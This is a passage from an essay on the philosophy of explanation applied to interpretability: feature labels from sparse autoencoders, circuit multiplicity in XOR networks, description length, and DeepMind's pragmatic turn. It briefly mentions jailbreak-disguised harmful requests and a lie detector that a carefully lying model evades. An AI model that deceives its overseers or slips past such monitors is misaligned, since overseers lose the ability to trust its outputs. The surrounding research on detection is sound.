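- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show that it is wrong.

The label "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" is about the model and is easy to falsify. It is ontic if the feature is a real part of the network's computation rather than a by-product of the sparse autoencoder. It isn't causal-mechanistic, because it links the words to an activation several layers later without describing the steps in between.

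The definition of faithfulness, however, requires predicted activations to match actual ones, which is also the aim of simulation. Requiring the match at every layer makes the test far harder to pass, but it still doesn't distinguish A from B. If a correct explanation of the whole network is changed only to say that the later layers read B instead of A, it still predicts the same states at every layer, because A and B have the same activation on every input. The altered explanation is perfectly faithful by this definition, even though it is wrong about the causes.

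Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more when they discuss how to recognise a faithful explanation. It should predict the activations at each layer, and those activations should also satisfy Harding's conditions under intervention. The altered explanation fails this requirement because it implies that removing A would make no difference. The definition would be better if it included interventions, so that predicted and actual states had to match both on ordinary inputs and after researchers change the states. The result is close to the revised predictive view, except that the explanation must also be an algorithm whose steps correspond to the network's layers.

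Even a perfectly faithful explanation may be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of a network's computation on one input is always available and is formally a proof of the network's output, but it is seldom illuminating. They also argue that an explanation which correctly predicts activations layer after layer, and passes Harding's tests, is probably close to the network's own, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. That argument is convincing only if few wrong explanations could do equally well.

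### Many mechanisms for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, for example as "at least one input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A mechanistic explanation has to identify which gates the network computes and which neurons compute them.

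They ran two searches, one starting from the network and the other from the algorithm. In the first, they listed the network's circuits, meaning subsets of its neurons and connections, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly when run alone. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate that were consistent with the gates feeding into it. In the second, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value on a different input, made the corresponding replacement in the network, and checked whether the two gave the same output, as they always do when the match is perfect.

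They then repeated both searches on networks with between two and five neurons in each hidden layer.

| Search | Explanations of the XOR network | Median, from the smallest to the largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| From the network to an algorithm | 85 perfect circuits with about 536 interpretations each, 45,543 in total | 38 to 910,000 |
| From an algorithm to the network | 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm | 8 to 3,700 |

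Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers of matches and interpretations per network are higher, because the searches left out some possibilities, such as gates spread over several neurons.

The figure of 45,543 is less worrying than it looks, because those interpretations only had to be consistent with the network's activations, while the 159 matches had to hold when the activations were changed. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, though a network may carry out a step twice. But the 159 include perfect matches for two different algorithms, which redundancy explains less naturally.

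Another result from 2025 suggests that the problem isn't limited to small networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if their states can be mapped to each other so that interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. Researchers usually use only linear mappings, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. This is because, if different inputs produce different internal states, each state still contains all the information about its input, and a sufficiently powerful mapping can run the algorithm itself. They perfectly mapped untrained language models to an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence, even though those models couldn't do the task.

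### What mechanists can reply

Hodgkin and Huxley also knew that many equations would fit their data, and biochemists later settled which was right by isolating the proteins. Interpretability researchers can't wait for better measurements, because they can already read every weight and activation exactly. They instead have to decide which interventions an explanation must hold under and which mappings to accept.

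One possibility is to accept only simple mappings. This blocks the triviality proof, but it assumes that networks encode information in simple ways, which needs its own evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some such assumption is unavoidable. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for instance, already assumes that features are linear directions and that few of them are active at once.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal tests. The interchange test covers only the neurons that the explanation mentions, but the full theory of causal abstraction requires researchers to account for every part of the network and justify any omission. This requirement would probably eliminate many of the rival explanations, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

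A mechanist might also doubt that toy networks are a good guide to large ones, and a little evidence supports this. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, perhaps because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. But the number did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

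Williams and colleagues question whether there should be a single answer. Biologists study mechanisms in organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the correct one. Williams and colleagues propose judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reply when two explanations describe a network at different levels of detail. It helps less with the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

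Causal tests seem better at ruling explanations out than at establishing them. If an explanation implies that removing A will have no effect, and removing A changes the output, then the explanation is wrong, however many alternatives exist. An explanation that passes has some support, but calling it *the* mechanism requires a search for alternatives. This limitation doesn't justify going back to prediction alone. Every explanation in the XOR count fits a network that computes the right outputs, so a test of outputs would accept all of them, along with many that fail the causal tests.

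### How much mechanism fits in one line

Craver places mechanistic models on a scale from sketches, which have gaps, to ideally complete descriptions. A model that reproduces a system's inputs and outputs without describing its internals is at the extreme sketch end of the scale. An ordinary feature label is a model of this sort, and more technical wording won't improve it. Craver warns that filler terms such as "encode", "represent" and "process" can stand for an activity that nobody has described. "Encodes a refusal to stop" is vaguer about when the feature fires than "active on *stop* after *don't* or *won't*", and it gives no more information about how the feature works, though it may sound more mechanistic.

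A slightly longer label can explain more by adding what the activation does ("and makes *believing* more likely next") and starting to describe where it comes from. In a standard language model, only attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, can make the state at "stop" depend on the word before it. So the label might continue, "an attention head copies the negation onto *stop*, and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination". This would be a mechanism sketch, with parts and an order of events, that still fits in a sentence or two. It would leave out the weights and whatever keeps the feature inactive elsewhere.

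Mechanists would disagree about which version is good enough. On Woodward's account, a label that correctly gives a cause and an effect explains something, because we can use it to answer what-if questions about both the text and the feature. Craver would also want an explanation to describe the parts and how they are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long dispute on this point, in which critics of Craver argue that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Craver accepts that a complete description would overwhelm any human reader, and that the right amount of detail depends on what the model is for.

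Woodward raised a similar difficulty for Salmon's theory. Nobody can explain the behaviour of a gas by following every molecule, and saying only that the gas consists of colliding molecules explains very little. Physicists make general assumptions about how the molecules' speeds are distributed and derive the gas laws from those. Researchers have no agreed theory yet of which details of a neural network can safely be averaged away.

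Researchers have produced much fuller explanations of small parts of networks. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes the usual steps: break the system into parts and operations, work out which part performs which operation, and recombine them in a model of the whole. Rabiza's examples include work at OpenAI by Cammarata and colleagues (2021), who studied how one circuit in an image classifier detects curves. They aimed to understand it well enough to build the same algorithm into a new network by hand. An explanation like that takes many pages, and nobody could read one for each of 16 million features.

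## The unificationist view: an explanation must connect many facts with few patterns

The predictive and mechanistic views both let us judge an explanation on its own. Unificationists think we have to judge the whole collection of explanations together, because we understand a subject better when we can derive more facts about it from fewer assumptions. By that standard, 16 million accurate labels could leave us understanding a network almost as poorly as before, since each label is one more fact to accept. The view also suggests that, of the many mechanisms Méloux and colleagues found for one small network, we should prefer the one whose parts also account for something else the network does.

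### From laws to patterns of argument

*Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) uses the kinetic theory of gases as its main example. The theory treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, which lets physicists derive the approximate relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman argues that if the theory did only this, it would replace one brute fact with another. But the same laws also yield the rate at which gases diffuse, the heat needed to warm them, the orbits of the planets and the way objects fall. Physicists once had to accept each of these regularities separately, but now they need to accept only the laws of mechanics.

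Someone could join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman rules this out by counting only statements that we could have separate grounds for accepting. We can have good evidence for a gas law without any for Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so a statement that joins them still counts as several laws.

Friedman's way of counting ran into technical difficulties. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) develops a proposal from 1981 and counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with some words replaced by blanks, together with instructions for filling the blanks and a note of which lines follow from which. One of Kitcher's examples is Mendel's explanation of inheritance. In a simple version, a trait has two gene variants, one of which is dominant, and each parent passes on either of its variants with probability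 ½. Filling in "tall" and "short" explains why about three quarters of the offspring of certain pea plants are tall, and filling in seed colours explains a similar ratio of yellow to green.

For Kitcher, a set of argument patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning ones that put tighter limits on what can fill their blanks. These criteria explain why some true explanations are bad. If a magician casts a spell on some salt, "all hexed salt dissolves in water" is true and predicts that the salt will dissolve. But chemists already have a pattern that covers both hexed and unhexed salt, so citing the spell adds a pattern without adding any conclusions.

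### What this asks of a feature explanation

Feature labels also fit a pattern:

- Feature F fires on text of kind C and nowhere else.
- This passage contains text of kind C.
- So F fires in this passage.

The pattern is very lax because any description can replace C, and each feature needs a new first premise. So the labels in a dictionary of 16 million features don't necessarily unify the network, even though they all fit the pattern.

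Suppose instead that a dictionary has twenty features like the "stop" feature, each of which fires on a different verb after "don't" or "won't". One account might cover them all: an attention head copies the negation onto the next verb, and each feature responds to its own verb when the negation is there. If researchers then find that "never stop" also triggers the "stop" feature, because the head copies "never" as well, the common account implies that "never worry" will trigger the "worry" feature. Twenty separate labels would not imply this, even if each was accurate on all the text tested.

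In *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion to their paper on explanatory faithfulness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want interpretability researchers to look for building blocks that recur across tasks within a model and across models. One candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. There is evidence that models reuse induction heads for many tasks, but attempts to show that different models learn the same features and algorithms have had mixed results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

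### Co-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give the idea a mathematical form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the observations, and let P(xᵢ | E) be the probability that explanation E gives to one of them. The co-explanation of E is

CoEx(E) = log₂ [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

The numerator is the probability of all the observations together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. Co-explanation is therefore the part of an explanation's success that comes from connecting observations. Unification is the expected value of co-explanation over the observations that might occur, so it measures how strongly an explanation connects observations in general, not just those already made.

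Take two features that each fire in half of all passages and always fire together. One account treats them as independent, and the other treats them as effects of a single cause. For a passage in which both fire:

| | Probability that the first fires | Probability that the second fires | Probability that both fire | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | ½ | ½ | ¼ | log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0 bits |
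| One common cause | ½ | ½ | ½ | log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit |

The accounts predict each feature equally well, so scoring features one at a time cannot distinguish between the accounts. The common-cause account gains one bit on every passage, including those where both features are inactive, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 passages.

It is also risky, because a single passage in which only one feature fires would refute it. Suppose we soften it to allow such exceptions in 2% of passages, split equally between the two features. It then gains log₂(0.49/0.25), or about 0.97 bits, whenever the features agree and loses log₂(0.25/0.01), or about 4.6 bits, whenever they don't, so one exception cancels the gain from almost five agreements.

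I think this measure captures only part of what unificationists want. The statement "these two features always fire together" scores the same bit without mentioning a cause. The example also assumes that the reader can't see the text, but in a simulation test the reader can. If both features have exact labels, that reader can give every actual activation a probability of 1. The joint probability is then also 1, so co-explanation is log₂ 1 = 0 even if the features have a common cause. A common account can improve on exact separate labels only by being shorter or by covering cases that the labels don't.

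### How the framework rates sparse autoencoders

Co-explanation and unification are two of the explanatory virtues listed by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who define such virtues as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They put the most weight on simplicity, success with new observations, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it would make it less accurate or more complicated without a matching gain.

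Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAE explanations a mixed assessment. The explanations are falsifiable, and researchers test them on data left out of training. They also have some co-explanatory power, because one dictionary has to account for every internal state in a layer. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the explanations poorly for their use of general laws and doubt that they are hard to vary. Some features help to reconstruct the internal state but have little effect on what the model does next, like feature B in the previous section, so researchers could freely change the explanation of such a feature. Researchers also tend to enlarge dictionaries without a clear justification, which resembles adding epicycles to a theory of planetary motion.

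Circuits, the mechanistic alternative, do no better on unification. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time, and their methods don't favor explanations in which two related tasks share components.

### How a larger dictionary can score better and explain less

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, a feature from a smaller dictionary often breaks up into several narrower features. They call this feature splitting. One dictionary had dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

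Splitting a feature can improve scores. In the earlier ten-word example, the label "*stop* after *don't*" scored 0.67 because the feature also fired after "won't". If a larger dictionary has separate features for "don't stop" and "won't stop", the labels "*stop* after *don't*" and "*stop* after *won't*" each score 1.0. The average score rises, but the explanation now has two labels, and neither shows that the features have anything in common. The single label "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" would have covered the same firings.

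Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a way to count this cost. Imagine using an SAE to send a model's internal states to a friend. For each token, you send the list of active features and their strengths, and your friend uses the dictionary to rebuild the state. The description length is the number of bits you need, and the minimum description length principle recommends the shortest description that is accurate enough. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the length per token is at most about

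L₀(B + log₂ D).

The log₂ D bits identify which feature is active, so a larger dictionary pays for itself only if it reduces the number of active features enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing GPT-2's internal states, with B = 7:

| Method | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the 768 numbers directly | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
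| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

I calculated the last figure from the paper's formula. The paper reports 13,993, apparently because it multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding it. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure. The comparison is slightly biased toward the SAE, because it recovers only 93% of the variance while the other two methods are exact.

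These figures leave out the dictionary, which you would send only once. Leaving it out makes sense for a computer with a lot of data to transmit, but a person has to read the labels. At ten words each, the labels for 16 million features would total 160 million words.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also work out when splitting is worthwhile. Let A and B now be two simple yes-or-no features, such as "negation" and "the verb *stop*". An SAE can learn just these two and add them when both are present. Or it can learn three features that never fire together: A alone, B alone, and both. If A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, their formulas give:

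| | Active features per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (both on 1% of tokens): two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Unrelated: three features | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| Closely related (both on 9% of tokens): two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Closely related: three features | 0.11 | 0.598 |

An SAE that only minimises the number of active features will always have three entries: A, B and their combination. Minimising description length adds the combination only when A and B occur together often enough for the extra entry to shorten the total description.

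A hierarchy can shorten the description further. A conventional SAE might learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird" as separate features, a pattern related to feature absorption. Sending "animal" first and adding "bird" only when it applies takes fewer bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The largest and sparsest dictionaries contained near-copies of whole digits, and the densest ones contained small fragments and blurs. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. A unificationist would hope for this kind of result. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi overstate it when they write that description length solved the problem of unwanted splitting, since the evidence consists of a calculation and one set of simple images.

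The shortest description isn't always the most useful one, since it can be as unreadable as a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together. This requirement rules out some of the most compact descriptions and limits how much the explanation of one feature can depend on the others.

### Backward explanations and false unity

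Kitcher can't appeal to causation to show that a flagpole's height explains its shadow rather than the reverse, since on this account our causal beliefs come from our best explanations. Kitcher argues instead that we already explain the sizes of things, from towers to mountains, by how they originated and what happened to them since. Explaining heights by shadows would add another pattern, which wouldn't work for objects in the dark. Someone could appeal to the shadow an object *would* cast, but covering glass, stars and DNA molecules would take a long list of unrelated dispositions, and Kitcher rules out such artificial categories.

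This reply is weaker for neural networks. If different texts always produce different internal states, as Sutter and colleagues assumed in their proof, one could in principle derive the text from the state in every case. This backward derivation would cover as many facts as the forward one. Kitcher could answer that it needs more patterns or less strict ones, but an intervention is more convincing because changing the text changes the state, but not the reverse. I think unificationists about neural networks should accept causal tests as a separate requirement.

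The single argument pattern "P, therefore P" yields every fact, but it unifies them only trivially. Kitcher rules it out because any statement can replace P, though *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary nor Sufficient for Explanation* argues that his criterion still allows facts to explain themselves. Similarly, the label "active on certain words in certain contexts" is true of nearly every feature. The simulation test helps rule out such labels, because a reader could predict almost nothing from them.

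A label such as "negations, shades of blue or legal Latin", which merges three features into one, is harder to rule out. Kitcher's ban on artificial categories relies on the categories we already find natural, and a network might have learned others. But Kitcher lets scientists adopt new categories if they can answer existing objections to them. For a network, that could mean showing that later layers treat all three kinds of text alike.

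The philosopher David Lewis raised a more basic worry, which Kitcher puts as the question "What if the world isn't unified?" If the real causes are unrelated, someone determined to find unity will impose it. Roland, in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, finds Kitcher's reply unsatisfactory. The worry seems at least as serious for neural networks. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, and a large set of unrelated rules of thumb might produce them. The correct account of such a network would be the long list of labels rather than a tidy summary.

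A unificationist can respond by treating unity as a hypothesis to test feature by feature. Measuring description length helps guard against false generalisations, because every exception adds bits to the description. If the features are unrelated, the shortest accurate description is a list of them. Unificationists would then have to conclude that people can predict the network but can't understand it very well, which seems reasonable to me.

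### The evidence so far

Very little experimental work tests this view. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged their digit features by looking at them and measured no simulation scores, so it remains unclear how often splitting raises scores in real dictionaries. The ratings in the virtues framework are two researchers' judgements. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also builds on minimum description length and proposes judging explanations by their faithfulness and complexity. General theories of learning have also had limited success. Schuster and Boge note that the information bottleneck, the idea that networks learn by discarding whatever in the input doesn't help predict the output, applies only to a limited class of models.

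The most relevant results that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss concern compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Checking every input would give the exact accuracy but take a lot of computation, so a good explanation should guarantee a figure nearly as high with much less. Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that faithful mechanistic explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. This supports a link between understanding and compression, but as of 2025 nobody knew how to apply the method to much larger models. The work also doesn't compare one account of many features with many separate labels.

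Existing tools would allow a more direct test. Researchers could take a family of related features, such as the twenty for negated verbs, and write a common account based on ten of them. One reader would get that account and another the ten separate labels, and both would predict when the remaining ten features fire. If the common account is worth having, the first reader should do better.

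## The pragmatic view: the right test depends on the question and the task

The predictive, mechanistic and unificationist views each propose one standard for every explanation. Pragmatists reject any single standard because they hold that an explanation answers somebody's question, and a text that answers one question well may be useless for another. On this view, nobody can grade the label "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" without first saying what they want to know or do.

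### Explanations as answers

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a fault in the brakes, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. These answers can't be combined into one complete answer, because each expert holds fixed something that another varies. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what would have happened with a clear view of the road, while the carriage-builder does the opposite.

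Van Fraassen analyses a why-question into three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the questioner wants explained.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives, of which only the topic is true.
- The relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as an answer.

"Because he was hungry" is a good answer to why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but a bad answer to why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. The relevance relation can also change. A father who asks why the porch light is on probably wants to hear that the family is expecting company. But if he is rewiring the house and fears a short circuit, he wants to hear that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb through it.

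Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In one of his examples, the topic is one of ten alternatives that start with a probability of 0.099 each, and another 990 share the remaining 0.01. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.09 but puts every other alternative at about 0.001, so the topic, which was tied with nine others, becomes much more probable than any of them.

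This analysis clarifies why the label "the word *stop*" could score 1.0 once "bus depot" had replaced "bus stop" in the test text. The label is a good explanation of why the feature fired on the first "stop" rather than on "at", but not of why it fired there rather than on the "stop" in "bus stop". Choosing the text for a simulation test means choosing a contrast class, and replacing "bus stop" removed the harder contrast.

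Van Fraassen also thinks that context can reverse an explanation. In a story about a tower, its height explains the length of its shadow, until a maid reveals that the owner chose the height so that the shadow would reach a certain terrace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports the obvious reply that the owner's desire for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. This reply seems right, and it means that the story doesn't show that the direction of causation depends on anyone's interests.

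Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a broader objection in 1987. If nothing limits the relevance relation, someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen can answer that context only selects among factors that accepted science already treats as relevant. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something. Interpretability researchers often face such disagreements because they have no settled theory of which facts about a network are relevant to which others.

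### Three questions about the "stop" feature

Someone who asks why the feature fires in one place and not another wants to know what distinguishes some pieces of text from others. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all suit this question, as long as the test includes the places they are asking about. These tests are less suitable when a mechanist asks the same question, because the mechanist might want to know which attention head copied the negation onto "stop".

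Suppose instead that the model continues "don't stop" with "believing", and someone asks why the feature's firing changed the output. An answer has to explain why the model favoured "believing" over the words it would have favoured without the firing, and that depends on the later layers. Researchers could test an explanation by having a reader use it to predict what switching the feature off will do, and then switching it off. A simulation test can't replace this one, because it gives features A and B the same score although only A affects the output.

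A third person might ask why training produced the feature. Perhaps "don't stop" and "won't stop" had similar continuations in the training text, so the model could reduce its errors with less capacity by using one shared feature instead of two. Researchers could test this by training copies of the model on text in which the two phrases have different continuations, and checking whether the shared feature still forms. They would also need to train sparse autoencoders of several sizes on each copy, because a larger autoencoder might split the feature even if the model hadn't changed. Tests on the finished network alone can't answer this question, because networks with different training histories could contain the same feature.

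Simulation is a suitable test only for answers to the question of when a feature fires, which is the only question most labels try to answer. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein treats an explanation as the product of an act of explaining, and argues that we can't understand or evaluate the product without considering the act. Explainer models are usually instructed to describe what activates a feature, and they write their labels before anyone has asked a particular question. An engineer who later uses such a label to choose an edit is using an answer to a different question. Philosophers still dispute how far Achinstein's point extends. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* argues that it fails to undermine Hempel's distinction between pragmatic explanations and those that don't depend on an audience.

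### The change of direction at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar position through disappointing experiments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team gave up the aim of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. Under the new approach, which Neel Nanda described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, researchers should start from a long-term goal, such as making future models believe that nobody is testing them. They should then find a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if those fail.

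Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year they worked on reconstructing internal states more accurately, but Nanda says they learned little about whether the technique was useful. They learned more once they asked what they could do with it.

In the main experiment, reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to rely on relevant concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data. They therefore expected it to work better on unfamiliar requests than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the whole internal state.

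The classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks absent from the training data. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the test data. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Those that used about 20 features fit the training data well, but their scores dropped more than the linear probe's on the test data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

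Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded useful information. A linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the internal state scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original state. On familiar requests the difference was only 0.002, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across 113 classification tasks. For each task, they trained several kinds of classifier, picked the one that did best on validation data, and tested it on new data. When they added SAE classifiers to five standard methods, an SAE classifier did best on validation data in 14 of the tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAEs brought no overall gain when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. A companion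 post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger simple method to compare them with.

In a smaller experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tested feature labels directly. For three tasks on which SAE classifiers had performed poorly on altered text, they had one language model label the eight most relevant features and another rank the labels by relevance. For detecting the phrase "living room", the second model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score on altered text by 0.024 in that task and 0.052 in another, but in the third, identifying politicians, the classifier needed all eight. Three tasks are too few to show how often labels help in this way, but the experiment measures how useful labels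 are for a particular task, which a simulation score does not.

Smith and colleagues also found that the usual way of averaging label scores can be misleading. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 readable features that score 0.9 and each fire on 0.01% of tokens, and 100 unreadable ones that score 0.1 and each fire on 20% of tokens. The average over features is 0.89, which is the relevant figure for someone browsing the dictionary at random. But about 20 of the 21 features active on a typical token are unreadable, so someone trying to understand the model's response to a particular prompt would care about the average weighted by how often features fire, which is only 0.14.

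SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, a use it hadn't planned to test. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one didn't. The researchers corrected the data, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too. Nanda concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or manipulate. Even for suggesting hypotheses, the advantage of SAEs is uncertain, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using them.

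### Did the experiments ask the right question?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test what SAEs are for. Even if an SAE split the internal state perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier built on a few of them might not perform better on new data. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where researchers have no data that isolates the thing they care about. For instance, researchers could remove gender-related features from the profession classifier that used gender as a shortcut, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well there, which makes the case less impressive.

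A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had changed direction because of many results, including failures on other tasks and known defects in SAEs. The researcher argued that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses for them shouldn't be so hard to find.

Another participant in the discussion with Marks made a point that fits van Fraassen's view. The experiment used people's definition of harmful intent, which gave an advantage to a probe trained on people's labels. The model might use a slightly different concept that agrees with the human one in most cases. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse at predicting the labels but might do better at predicting which requests the model refuses. The experiment tested only whether a request is harmful, which is a different question from whether the model treats it as harmful.

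### Objections to working by proxy

When people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted to measure. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any model that lies more carefully. This failure is hard to notice because researchers use proxies when they can't measure the real goal.

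The team's answer is to look regularly for ways a proxy could fail, and to replace it when it does. Holding back whole types of jailbreak, as Smith and colleagues did, is a good precaution. But it only guards against failures that someone has thought of, and nobody has a general method for detecting the others. This is no reason to return to simulation scores, which are also proxies and which some explainers now optimise directly.

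In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh worries that the pragmatic approach may drive out research into a network's internals, which takes extra work but must compete with methods that skip that work. A project might discover how a network represents something and still end because a simple prompt did better on the chosen task. Yogesh argues that researchers would eventually count only improved metrics as progress. The team can reply that a proxy task may itself test understanding, since the task can be to make a prediction about the network that could turn out wrong, such as "Switching off this feature will make *believing* less likely." That answers the charge that pragmatists must ignore understanding, but not the worry about incentives, because it is easier to judge which method did better on a task than whether understanding has improved.

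A method that is useful today may also be less useful on new models. Linear probes beat SAEs on two small models from 2024, which is weak evidence about much more capable ones. The team partly accepts this. It expects methods to carry over better than particular findings, and it recommends studying the newest models because some behaviour that matters for safety appears only in them. Mechanistic findings can also go out of date, but researchers can tell when this has happened by checking whether the new model still has the same parts. Someone who knows only that a tool worked may keep using it after it stops working, much as Povinelli's chimpanzees kept following their rule after he turned the tube over.

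A tool can also work for reasons nobody understands. Smith and colleagues don't know why their linear probe did so well. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many related ones, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. An AUROC of 0.999 is consistent with both explanations, though the probe might have different weaknesses in each case.

A pragmatist can answer that a monitor needs a low error rate on varied and realistic tests, and that its users don't need an explanation of the feature it relies on. Van Fraassen gives this view some support, since he holds that a theory's usefulness is a reason to use it but not a reason to think it true. The same distinction limits what a pragmatist can claim. If steering with a feature labelled "deception" makes a model more honest, that is a reason to steer with it, but only weak evidence that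 the label is correct.

### A rival criterion or a rule for choosing?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which interests might affect explanation. Interests might determine only which question we ask, a claim Hempel or Salmon could have accepted without changing their theories. Or they might also determine whether an answer counts as an explanation, even after we fully specify the question. Only the second claim makes pragmatism a rival to the other views.

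For neural network features, the weaker claim seems to be enough. Whether people ask how turning off a feature changes the output depends on their purposes, but the network determines the answer. Pragmatism is then mainly a rule for choosing among the tests that the other views provide.

The pragmatic view implies that a simulation score can't be a general grade for an explanation, and that leaving out the mechanism isn't always a defect. Van Fraassen argues that an all-knowing being with no particular interests would have no explanations, only the information needed to give them. A complete record of a network's weights and activations is information of this sort.

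The rule also suggests how to handle the many mechanisms that Méloux and colleagues found in one small network. They note that a pragmatist could ask only for successful prediction or control and accept several incompatible explanations. This works until the explanations imply different results for something the user plans to do. If an engineer wants to remove a neuron that is essential in one explanation and plays no part in another, the engineer has to run the causal test to find out which is right.

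The main practical difficulty is that people often label features long before they know how they will use the labels. Publishing each label with the question it answers and the test it passed would partly solve this, because readers would be less likely to mistake evidence about when a feature fires for evidence about what it does.

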